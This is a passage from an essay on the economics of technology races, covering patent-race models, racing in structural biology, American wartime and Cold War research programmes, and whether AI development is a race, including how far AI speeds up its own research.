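Two laboratories give the best result overall, but firms will keep entering until there are nine. The ninth can expect to win 10.5, slightly more than it pays. But it adds only 0.6 to the expected value of the invention, because most of its gain comes from reducing the other firms' chances. A tenth would lose money. Racing therefore brings the invention forward by nearly nine years compared with a single laboratory, but it duplicates a great deal of effort. In Loury's own model, firms also choose how much to invest. Each invests less as the number of rivals grows, but the invention still arrives sooner.

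Whether so much duplication is wasteful depends on how much the invention is worth to everyone else. If society valued it at 1,000 while the winner still received 100, the best number of laboratories would be seven, close to the nine that would enter.

In Loury's model, a firm's past work does not affect its chance of success next year, so no firm can fall behind. In 1985 and 1987, Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied races with several stages, in which each firm can see how far its rival has got. Suppose each stage costs 30 and the prize is worth 100. A firm with three stages left would gain 10 if it had no rival. But if a rival has only one stage left and can finish for 30, the firm that is behind would probably lose even if it kept spending. It does better to give up, and the leader then no longer needs to hurry.

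Competition can therefore be intense when rivals are evenly matched, but may almost disappear when one has a clear lead. The weaker ruler in Hoffman's model does not fight for a similar reason. Harris and Vickers later worked with Philippe Aghion on the step-by-step model that his 2005 paper extends. Researchers have since adapted patent-race models to competition between AI developers.

### Structural biologists and the fear of being second

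Hurrying to be first may make an invention worse, though it does not in the examples so far. A review in the legal journal Jotwell notes a long-standing worry that rewarding the first person to file a patent encourages inventors to file early and refine their inventions less. Scientists have a similar incentive to hurry, since most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes first.

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) models this choice. A scientist who spends longer on a project produces better work but runs a greater risk that someone else will publish first. Important problems attract more people, so scientists working on them have more reason to rush. The model therefore predicts that the most important projects will be the most poorly executed.

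Hill and Stein tested the prediction in structural biology, where they could measure quality objectively. To work out a protein's three-dimensional shape, researchers in this field grow a crystal of the protein, expose it to X-rays, and build a model of the molecule from the resulting pattern. They deposit the model in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits them, and how many implausible angles the model contains. Hill and Stein combined these scores into one measure of quality for 20,434 newly solved structures.

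They measured a project's potential by predicting how often other researchers would cite it, using only facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein, the species it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. These predictions explained about 18% of the variation in the structures' citation rankings. To measure rivalry, they looked for near-identical proteins that two teams had worked on at the same time. They counted a race whenever the losing team had deposited its structure before the winner's became public. This measure misses races in which one team gave up before depositing its structure.

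Hill and Stein compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. In ordinary university and company laboratories, about 6% of the low-potential projects were in a race, and the share was nearly four percentage points higher among high-potential projects. The high-potential projects took about two and a half months less, compared with an average of around 1.8 years, and their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. These times run from the X-ray experiment to the deposit, so they exclude the often slow work of growing crystals.

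Important proteins might be harder to solve, which could explain the lower quality of work on them. Adjusting for the size of the molecule reduced the difference in quality by only about a tenth, but size is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Hill and Stein also looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams tasked with solving a wide variety of proteins. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they had less reason to fear that a rival would publish first. If difficulty explained the whole difference, the quality of their work should have fallen as much on important proteins as it did at other laboratories.

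| High-potential compared with low-potential projects | Ordinary laboratories | Ordinary laboratories, minus the difference in structural-genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 2.5 months shorter | Over 4 months shorter |
| Quality | 0.7 standard deviations lower | 0.4 standard deviations lower |

The structural-genomics groups spent slightly longer on important proteins. The quality of their work on these proteins still fell somewhat, either because the proteins were harder or because the groups felt some competition too. Hill and Stein therefore treat 0.4 as a cautious estimate of the effect of competition. The comparison is valid only if a protein's difficulty rises with its potential in the same way for both kinds of laboratory, which is plausible but impossible to check fully.

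They also ran an experiment, asking 309 structural biologists about an imaginary project. Those told that a rival was probably working on it said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told they were probably alone. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of quality control. A survey of 8,237 researchers found similar responses in most of the other fields it covered, though these answers show only what people expected to do.

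Lower quality matters when other people rely on the work. A rough model may be enough to show what a protein does, but designing a drug to fit the protein usually requires a resolution of 2.5 angstroms or better (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre). About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories did not meet this standard.

Later researchers made up about three-quarters of the quality lost through racing, but usually had to repeat the whole experiment to do so. The first improved version took an average of 3.1 years to appear, whereas racing had saved a few months. Hill and Stein estimate that repeated work since 1971 has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion, assuming $120,000 per structure. Other assumptions about the cost per structure widen the range to $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. The upper figures count every repeated structure, so they probably include work that scientists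 would have done anyway. Even the lower figures exceed the roughly $1 billion cost of the main American structural-genomics programme.

These costs arose even though losing a race was seldom ruinous, so a moderate advantage for the winner was apparently enough to make people rush. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that the losing team was only 2.6% less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention.

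Structural biologists once had an informal way to avoid racing each other. When a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, others usually left it alone to finish. In Hill and Stein's model, crystallisation is the right point to stop a race, because having several teams makes it more likely that one will get the project started, but a second team adds nothing after that. The custom became too difficult to enforce as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained, and researchers now keep their projects secret. Some journals have tried another remedy, promising to judge a paper on its merits even if a rival has just published the same result.

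## Research programmes of the Second World War and the Cold War

Governments sometimes pay for new technology directly because they fear what a rival will do with it. The American programmes of the Second World War and the Cold War are among the largest examples. Economists have measured what some of these programmes achieved, and the results are more mixed than people who call for a new Manhattan Project or "moonshot" usually assume.

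### How the radar programme worked

Before 1940, the US federal government funded very little research outside agriculture, and many academics feared they would lose their scientific freedom if they took its money. In June 1940, the engineer Vannevar Bush and several colleagues persuaded President Roosevelt to fund research on weapons. Their committee soon grew into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) reports that OSRD signed more than 2,200 contracts worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the pre-war share.

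One of OSRD's main projects was radar, which locates ships and aircraft by bouncing radio waves off them. Microwaves, which are very short radio waves, give a sharper picture from a smaller set, but American work on them had stalled. In 1940 Britain gave the Americans the cavity magnetron, a device that could produce powerful microwaves. Radar was too complex to divide easily among separate teams, so OSRD concentrated the research in a new Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Government money removed the financial risk, and the laboratory didn't have to look for customers because the armed forces wanted the equipment as soon as it worked. The laboratory also connected physicists with manufacturers and military users, who could quickly tell them about problems.

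Patents remained in force, and many OSRD contracts let firms keep the rights to their inventions. Senator Harley Kilgore complained that this turned publicly funded research into private property. But under a 1918 law, a patent holder could not stop a contractor from using an invention in government work and could only claim compensation from the government, so ownership disputes did not have to delay production.

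MIT claimed in 1946 that five years of work on radar had advanced the field by 25 years. MIT was judging its own laboratory, but Gross and Sampat agree that OSRD pushed most of the technologies it funded well beyond their prewar state.

Fear of Germany and Japan explains the sudden funding but not why it achieved so much, since the Germans and Japanese had just as much reason to fear defeat. On the American side, OSRD relied mainly on cooperation. A single buyer can avoid much of the duplication in the patent-race example, where nine laboratories entered when two would have been best. Kilgore doubted that OSRD had found the best arrangement, and thought it slowed progress by favouring big companies and a few universities. Rivalry supplied the budget, but how much it bought depended on cooperation, so nobody can divide the gains neatly between the two.

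The urgency also held back longer-term research. Skilled researchers were scarcer than money at OSRD, and its first condition for any project was that it would help win the war. For example, it gave the atomic bomb priority over advanced rockets because it saw rockets as weapons for future wars.

### Patents after the war

Gross and Sampat studied whether this burst of research had lasting effects. They divided the country into "clusters", each covering one technology area in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT. They identified 3,137 patented inventions that OSRD had funded, calculated the funded share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948, and followed patenting from 1930 to 1970.

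Before 1940, patenting grew at similar rates in clusters that would later receive a lot of OSRD money and clusters that would receive little. The two groups diverged after the war. Among clusters with some funding, those with twice the funded share had about 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970, relative to prewar levels. The most heavily funded clusters were then producing 40 to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no funding. In Middlesex, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to their prewar level, and by 1965 had risen to more than ten times that level.

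Most of the later growth came from firms that had not held OSRD contracts and from patents that did not cite wartime inventions. Growth was also about as strong where the government funded little research after the war as where it funded more. Gross and Sampat conclude that the wartime work brought together enough people and firms with new skills to attract others, so the clusters kept growing by themselves.

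However, the effect came entirely from the 5% of counties that had patented most in the 1930s, so the money did not create centres of invention from nothing. Patenting fell after the war in clusters that had received only a little OSRD funding, which suggests that some of the growth elsewhere came from research that had moved there. Gross and Sampat compared the United States with Britain and France to look for a national gain. In the most heavily funded technologies, American patenting rose over 50% more after the war than British and French patenting did. This makes it less likely that research merely moved within the United States, but Britain and France had suffered far more damage in the war, so OSRD cannot account for the whole difference.

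OSRD may instead have chosen fields that were about to grow quickly anyway. Gross and Sampat reply that it chose them for immediate military use, and their reply is supported by the similar growth of chosen and other fields before 1940. But electronics accounts for most of the result, and it would probably have grown quickly at some point even without a war.

### Defence research in peacetime

Military research could also slow civilian technology by taking engineers away from private firms. *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) tests this with data on 26 industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over 23 years, and on French firms from 1980 to 2015.

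Governments may give research money to industries that are already doing well, which would make the money look more effective than it is. Moretti and colleagues therefore predicted each industry's defence funding from its usual share and changes in the national total. Suppose aerospace normally gets 40% of a country's defence research money and textiles get 1%. If a terrorist attack leads the government to spend another $100 million, the predicted increase is $40 million for aerospace and $1 million for textiles, however well either industry is doing.

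"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6% increase in research funded by firms. It estimates that $3.0 billion of defence research in the American aerospace industry in 2002 led to about $1.9 billion of extra private research. Government projects may help by paying for laboratories and training that firms can reuse, or by producing results they can build on.

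The effect on productivity was much smaller. When defence research rose by one percentage point of an industry's value added (its output minus the materials and services it buys), annual productivity growth rose from 0.98% to about 1.06%. Moretti and colleagues estimate that the one-third increase in American defence research after the attacks of September 2001 added only 0.005 percentage points to the country's annual productivity growth. The French data were too imprecise to confirm a causal effect on productivity.

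The study does not compare defence research with other public research, so it does not rule out that the same money would have done more good in medicine or energy. The benefits also crossed borders. When government-funded research in the American chemical industry increased, for instance, private research in the German chemical industry later increased. A country that funds research to get ahead of others may therefore help their industries too, despite military secrecy.

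### Factories in wartime and in the Depression

Much of the war's reputation for progress comes from wartime factories, which built over 300,000 aircraft in the United States alone. The economist Robert Gordon argued in 2016 that this mobilisation laid the foundations for the rapid growth that followed. Alexander Field disagrees. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025), he defends his findings that American manufacturing became less productive during the war and that little of what manufacturers learned was useful afterwards.

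Field measures total factor productivity, or how much factories produce from a given amount of labour and capital. He calculates its growth as

output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth

Between 1941 and 1948, manufacturing capital, including government-owned factories, grew by 6.75% a year. This should have raised output by about 2% a year without any extra work, but output per hour hardly increased. The table combines these results with wartime estimates from Field (2023), *The Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Between 1941 and 1948*.

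| Years | Change in manufacturing productivity, percent per year |
|---|---|
| 1929–41 | +3.05 |
| 1941–45 | −5.1 |
| 1941–48 | −1.4 |

These rates imply that productivity rose by more than 40% between 1929 and 1941, fell by almost a fifth during the war, and in 1948 was still about 9% below its 1941 level.

The fall can be reconciled with the well-documented drop in the cost of individual weapons as workers gained experience, because factories kept switching to new products. Suppose the cost of one bomber falls by 40%, from 100 to 60, and the cost of its successor then falls by 40%, from 300 to 180. If the new bomber is worth two of the old ones, the factory now spends 90 on what it used to make for 60. The B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the earlier B-24. It flew further and carried more, but there was no market test to show how much more it was worth.

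Shortages made matters worse, as firms hoarded materials and production stopped and started when supplies ran out. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* describes how Japan had cut off almost all of America's natural rubber by April 1942. In Hoffman's account of early modern Europe, rulers used the lessons of one war in the next, but in Field's account much of the wartime learning was lost because the United States stopped making most of the wartime products soon after the war ended, or even earlier.

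Gordon remains sceptical, and the wartime figures are weak because munitions made up roughly 40% of manufacturing output in 1944 and government economists assumed that their prices had not changed. Field therefore relies mainly on comparing 1941 with 1948, since conditions in both years were close to those of peacetime. By December 1941, the United States had spent only about 5% of what it would spend on defence between 1940 and the end of the war.

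In the 1930s, by contrast, the United States was at peace and in a depression, yet productivity grew quickly. Chemists and engineers kept their jobs while construction workers lost theirs, according to the Coolidge Review's *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*. This is good evidence that rapid progress does not require military rivalry. It is weaker evidence about commercial rivalry, because firms still competed for scarce customers. Field assumes that the fast growth of the 1930s would have continued without the war, which nobody can verify.

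Field's results are compatible with those of Gross and Sampat, because he measured factory productivity up to 1948, while they measured patenting, which rose sharply in the funded clusters only in the 1950s. The war could have disrupted manufacturing and still advanced electronics. If so, the lasting benefits came from a research programme that cost little compared with the fighting, and a government could in principle have paid for it in peacetime. Before 1940, though, the American government had shown little interest in funding such research.

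### Apollo before and after the landing

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and the United States created NASA the following year. In May 1961, President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely before the end of the decade. This goal gave the contest a clear end, so it shows what can happen to effort after someone wins a race. The spending figures come from an earlier draft, *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023).

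| Year | NASA's share of federal spending |
|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.9% |
| 1966 | 4.4% |
| 1970 | 1.92% |
| 1975–2000 | about 0.75% to 1% |

NASA and its contractors employed about 411,000 people in 1965 but 52,000 in 1988. The budget peaked three years before the landing in July 1969, so winning the race cannot explain the whole decline. Much of the money had paid for developing rockets and spacecraft, which was largely complete before the astronauts left. But nothing of similar size replaced Apollo after it succeeded, and NASA's share of federal spending returned to roughly what it had been when Kennedy spoke. The nuclear arms race, which had no defined end point, continued for another two decades.

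Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, studied whether Apollo made the wider economy grow. NASA hired firms that already had useful skills, and these firms might have grown anyway. To address this problem, Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify which technologies a space programme needed. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already specialised in those technologies. They compared these local industries with other industries and places from 1947 to 1992.

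In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said that the industries with the right skills grew by about 35 to 50% relative to the others. But they did not become much more productive, and the gains did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. Each dollar NASA spent raised local output by about 30 cents, which Florida State University (2026) compares with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general. The 2023 draft estimated $1.60, so the figure depends heavily on the method. That draft also found no local productivity spillovers.

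Kantor's explanation is that Apollo combined existing ideas and developed them faster, without adding much new knowledge. This would also explain why it had less effect on other industries than OSRD's work on radar and electronics seems to have had. However, the study covers only manufacturing in large urban counties, so it leaves out NASA's own research centres, its spending at universities and any benefits abroad. Better weather forecasts from satellites, for example, would hardly show up in the output of local factories. Whalley suggests judging such programmes mainly by how much people value completing the mission, and on that measure Apollo did what Kennedy had asked.

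### Two races against absent rivals

In Hoffman's model, a ruler whose rival does not compete wins the prize and spends nothing more. The model assumes that the ruler can see what his rival is doing. Twice in the twentieth century, the United States hurried to build a weapon before a rival could, when the rival was not making a comparable effort. Some people suspect that the AI race is based on a similar mistake.

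The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began with a reasonable fear that Germany might build them first. Scientists in Germany had discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, in late 1938. Leo Szilard, a Jewish physicist who had fled the Nazis, had already thought of the chain reaction that could turn fission into a bomb. In August 1939 he got Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt. Roosevelt approved a serious atomic programme in October 1941, and its annual cost eventually reached 0.4% of American national output.

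In June 1942, Germany's leaders decided against a full bomb programme. Their physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the workers and materials. German research continued on a much smaller scale. But the Germans kept this secret, so the Allies could not tell from their silence whether they had scaled back or were close to success. Allied scientists worked in secret too, which left few outsiders able to question whether there was a race. The scientists also knew that Hitler might win the war if he alone had the bomb, so a lack of evidence of a German bomb did little to reassure them.

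In November 1944, Allied investigators captured documents showing that Germany was far from building an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered. Fear of a German bomb therefore explains the project's start better than its continuation. Without that fear, the bomb would probably have arrived later, although nobody knows by how many years. Spies also passed the project's secrets to the Soviet Union, a future rival, which helped it develop the bomb it tested in 1949.

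The second mistake concerned intercontinental ballistic missiles, which can carry nuclear weapons. A month after Sputnik, a panel of experts warned President Eisenhower in the Gaither Report that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. The US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred of these missiles by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959. They feared that a surprise attack could destroy most American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg was then an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recalled that he and a colleague, both in their twenties, did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect.

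By Ellsberg's account, a 1961 intelligence estimate found that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, compared with about forty in the United States, so the missile gap was in America's favour. Soviet secrecy had let the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, bluff that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and American satellites had only recently begun to photograph the launch sites. American secrecy also helped the mistake persist. RAND's analysts believed they knew more about the danger than Congress or the public did, and they discussed it mostly with one another. The correct figure was classified above Top Secret, so few people could see it.

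Fear made the high estimates seem prudent. Suppose a planner thinks that ignoring a real gap would be 20 times as harmful as building unnecessary missiles. A 6% chance that the gap is real is then enough to justify building them. But this calculation leaves out how the other side will respond. The American build-up gave Soviet leaders a real reason to fear a first strike, and Khrushchev probably sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to offset that build-up. By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building intercontinental missiles in large numbers, and the two governments did not agree to limit them until 1972.

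## Whether AI development is a race, and whether rivalry speeds it up

In Hoffman's account, European rulers improved their guns because they fought repeatedly, spent heavily and could easily copy one another. Firms seem to innovate most when rivals are closely matched but still make some profit. AI developers now meet most of these conditions, which supports premise 3, the claim that rivalry over AI is of the same kind as these older rivalries. But people who call the contest a race usually also mean that whoever is ahead at a certain point will stay ahead for good, which was seldom true of the older rivalries.

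### How close the rivals are

Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, combines the results of many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale has no natural zero, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The table shows the best results of five developers in a spring 2026 comparison.

| Developer | Model | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 |
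| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

Newer models have since passed all of these. The intervals overlap so much that even the order of the top four is uncertain.

OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that, by Epoch's count, the lead has since changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Some of these changes were between two models from the same company. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes from one developer to another. With so few companies at the top, that many changes mean a developer can lose the lead and regain it, as Hoffman's larger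 kingdoms could recover from a defeat.

The United States and China are less evenly matched. American companies have developed every model that has led the index since 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. A seven-month lag would have been too short to notice in gunfounding in 1600. Whether it matters now depends on how much AI improves in that time.

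### A large prize and willing investors

In Hoffman's model, rivals spend heavily if the prize is large and they can raise resources cheaply. Both seem true of AI. Connor Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars each, although OpenAI has said that safety concerns will delay its sale. These valuations do not show which kind of contest investors expect. Investors could value both companies this highly if they expected them to share the market, or if they thought each had a fair chance of winning a much larger prize outright.

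Martin also cites a projection that capital spending on AI could reach 2.5% of American output in 2027. That is about six times the Manhattan Project's share at its height, although the data centres also serve paying customers and need no tax funding. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers are funded largely by investors rather than by revenue. It cites estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year and that staff numbers at the leading developers have doubled or tripled each year.

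Investors in AI can take their money elsewhere, unlike a king's subjects, who had to pay for his war whether or not they believed in it. When the heads of several AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, AI shares fell. Local opposition, which stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, is something like the tax revolts that restrained Hoffman's rulers.

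### How quickly advances spread

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numerical settings that training produces, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run it. The delay between the best closed model and an equally good open one roughly measures how quickly advances spread. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, more than a year passed before an open model, Meta's Llama-3-405B, matched GPT-4's abilities. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which worked through problems step by step before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the first very capable open model of this type.

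Since January 2026, open models have lagged by an average of four months on Epoch's index. The true lag may be longer, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, such as finding flaws in software.

Followers can also catch up with less computing power. In Epoch's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, close to the 150 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored the previous August. Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth as much computing power to train, though this comparison relies on an estimate for GPT-5 that Epoch labels speculative. But downloading a model doesn't provide the staff or chips needed to build its successor, just as a cannon design was of little use without workers skilled in casting metal.

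Easy copying helps trailing developers keep competing, but it reduces what the leader can earn. Brad DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, reasons that if the best model's edge over the others has shrunk from 26% to 6%, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market. The percentages mean little because the scale has no natural zero, but the frequent changes of leader support his conclusion. On this evidence, AI developers compete more like companies in a closely fought industry than like rivals in a patent race.

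### The dispute over a finish line

In *AI Race*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article from the time of GPT-4, Prasad and Welch argue that the United States has to compete with China, but they do not claim that the race has a finish line. They distinguish definite races, such as a marathon, from indefinite ones, such as the rivalry between Britain and Germany over battleships before the First World War. The AI competition they describe is also an arms race, which they class as indefinite because a country that falls behind can recover.

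They still think being behind even briefly is dangerous. Economically transformative AI could make one country's output grow faster than the other's, so the gap between them would keep widening. A large civilian economy also helps a country win long wars, as when American car manufacturers helped produce tanks and aircraft. And if China caught up for a while, its leaders might think they had to attack Taiwan soon or lose the chance.

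Their own examples partly undermine this case. Germany and Japan had better forces and some better weapons early in the Second World War, but lost to countries with larger economies. The leaders who felt it was now or never, in China in 1937 and in Japan in 1941, expected their position to get worse. An American lead that seemed about to become permanent could also tempt China's leaders to gamble.

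The political scientist Jeffrey Ding instead argues from the history of earlier great powers that national power depends more on how widely an economy adopts a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, than on who develops it first. If he is right, a seven-month lead in developing the best model matters less than how many factories and hospitals use AI well.

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander argued that being first to develop electricity, cars or computers made a few people rich but hardly changed the balance of power, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. He thought AI was more like the stealth bomber, where being two years behind means having a slightly worse version.

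The word "slightly" now understates the gap. The November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 129, while GPT-5.5, released 17 months later, scored 158. But a country with the older model still has AI, which is the distinction Alexander was making. He allowed one exception, in which AI reaches a threshold and then improves itself so fast that nobody can catch up. He doubted this would happen while computing power was often the scarce resource. He also thought that if it did, the developer would have no time to correct the system's faults and would lose control of it, so coming first would bring little benefit.

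Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, objects more generally that although AI developers are obviously hurrying, this does not show that hurrying is in their interests. She compares them to cities that each drag a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies can get one, without knowing whether it contains treasure or soldiers. This matters because people use the supposed need to race to justify risks to others and to dismiss any attempt at agreement as hopeless.

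Talk of a race can also create one, as fear of the missile gap did. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, has warned that this could happen between the United States and China.

### AI systems as additional researchers

Whether there is a finish line depends mostly on how far AI can speed up its own development. In Kremer's model, population growth and technological progress reinforce each other, and AI could create a similar loop without population growth. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, the systems do more of the research, and the research produces better algorithms. Chips limit how many AI systems can do research at once, much as farmland limits population in Kremer's model. If additional minds drive progress, they would do so whichever company was ahead, and even if it had no rivals.

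Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much AI contributes to AI development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company rates its research and development on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a human. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found that its model Claude worked at this level in 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. No area had reached AL5. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

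Anthropic produced these ratings itself, from Slack messages and other internal records. The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure speed. If the 26% refers to working time, and Claude did that part instantly while nothing else changed, research would still take 74% as long as before, making it only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, since supervising it takes time.

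Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research differ. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of his colleagues reject his conclusion. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic itself said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast.

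Anthropic's earlier evidence was more limited. METR (2026) reviewed what one of the company's risk reports had said about automated research and recommended larger staff surveys with more detailed answers. METR would probably have rejected the report's reassuring conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it after other evidence appeared.

AI has also improved at deciding what to try next in research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real projects. Its choice was as good as or better than a human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

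### When the feedback would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop could keep accelerating AI progress without any more staff or chips. By their calculation, it could if

(return to research) × (extra research per unit of capability) × (capability from better algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. They set it at 1 because research effort and the quality of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. An algorithm three times as good needs a third of the computing power for the same result. For the last term they use 6.5, which means making algorithms 1% better raises a model's score on Epoch's index by about 0.065 points.

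The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching to the newer model had that effect.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues start from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that using Claude made them four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since February 2025, when they assume the gain was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. They think fourfold is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would give only about 4% per point.

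Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% per point, a 1% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to another 0.56%, which leads to another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. Each round is smaller than the last, so the process needs new people or chips to keep going. At 15%, each round would be as large as the one before.

The average may not reflect a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, it would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. Their estimate is good evidence that the feedback was not self-sustaining on average over this period, but weak evidence about whether it will be next year.

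Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might not stay above it. If two parts of training each used half the computing power, and AI could improve only one of them, then cutting that part's computing needs to zero would double overall efficiency. Progress would then stop until AI could improve the other part too. Chips might also run short, because AI researchers would still have to test their ideas. Experiments, as opposed to the training of finished models, took about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. Some algorithms help only when a developer trains larger models. AI might also get better at improving algorithms, which are easy to check, without getting much better at messier work elsewhere in the economy.

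If the loop did sustain itself, a short lead could become far more valuable. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences between companies or countries could become large ones. Top scores on Epoch's index rose by about 15 points a year between February 2025 and April 2026. At that pace, a seven-month lead amounts to about nine points. If progress became ten times as fast, the same lead would amount to nearly 90 points, compared with the 33 that separate GPT-4 from GPT-5.5 Pro.

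This is the best argument for a finish line, but it depends on more than fast progress. The leader would have to stop rivals from copying its methods, which they now do within months, and have enough chips to use its better algorithms. It would also have to keep control of its systems and make its lead permanent before the loop slowed down. Nobody has shown that all these conditions will be met at once, though they are plausible enough that a government might reasonably worry about them.

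### What rivalry adds to speed

Progress sped up as the contest became closer. Top scores on Epoch's index rose by about 8 points a year from March 2023 to February 2025, a period that includes GPT-4's long lead, and by about 15 points a year over the following 14 months. One would expect this if closely matched developers tried harder. But step-by-step reasoning and far more chips also arrived during those years, so the timing alone cannot show that rivalry caused the speedup.

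Rivalry affects when companies release models. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company would bring some releases forward. Releasing a model earlier does not necessarily mean that the company can build it earlier, but a release can speed up rivals' research by giving them something to study.

Some of the largest advances spread through open publication. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design that OpenAI and others then used for their language models. Competition has since given developers a reason to publish less. Cunningham and colleagues found little public data on the computing power behind models released since 2024. They also note largely unpublished rules for how performance improves with more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

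In Kremer's equation, everyone can use every idea. But if one of five AI developers keeps a technique secret, the other four have to rediscover it, which wastes the work of researchers, human or artificial. Open models lag only a short time behind the leading models, which limits this waste but does not remove it.

Rivalry probably speeds up AI development mainly by attracting money. Investors who fear missing the winner pay for chips to run more experiments and more AI researchers. Some of this investment would happen without rivalry, because a single company with a profitable product would also want to expand, but it would have less to lose by waiting.

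The companies' statements suggest that this difference matters. Martin describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not take advantage. Such statements are easy to make, and shareholders would still put pressure on the companies even if a rival disappeared. Still, if the companies mean what they say, competition is making them develop AI faster than they would choose to on their own.

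## What racing does to safety among AI developers

If competition makes AI developers move faster than they otherwise would, safety can suffer in two ways. A developer might take people and chips away from safety work to build its models faster, or it might keep its safety team intact but finish a model before the team has learned enough. Researchers have described both cases mathematically, and they have recently begun to watch people and language models play simple versions of the race.

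### Cutting safety to finish first

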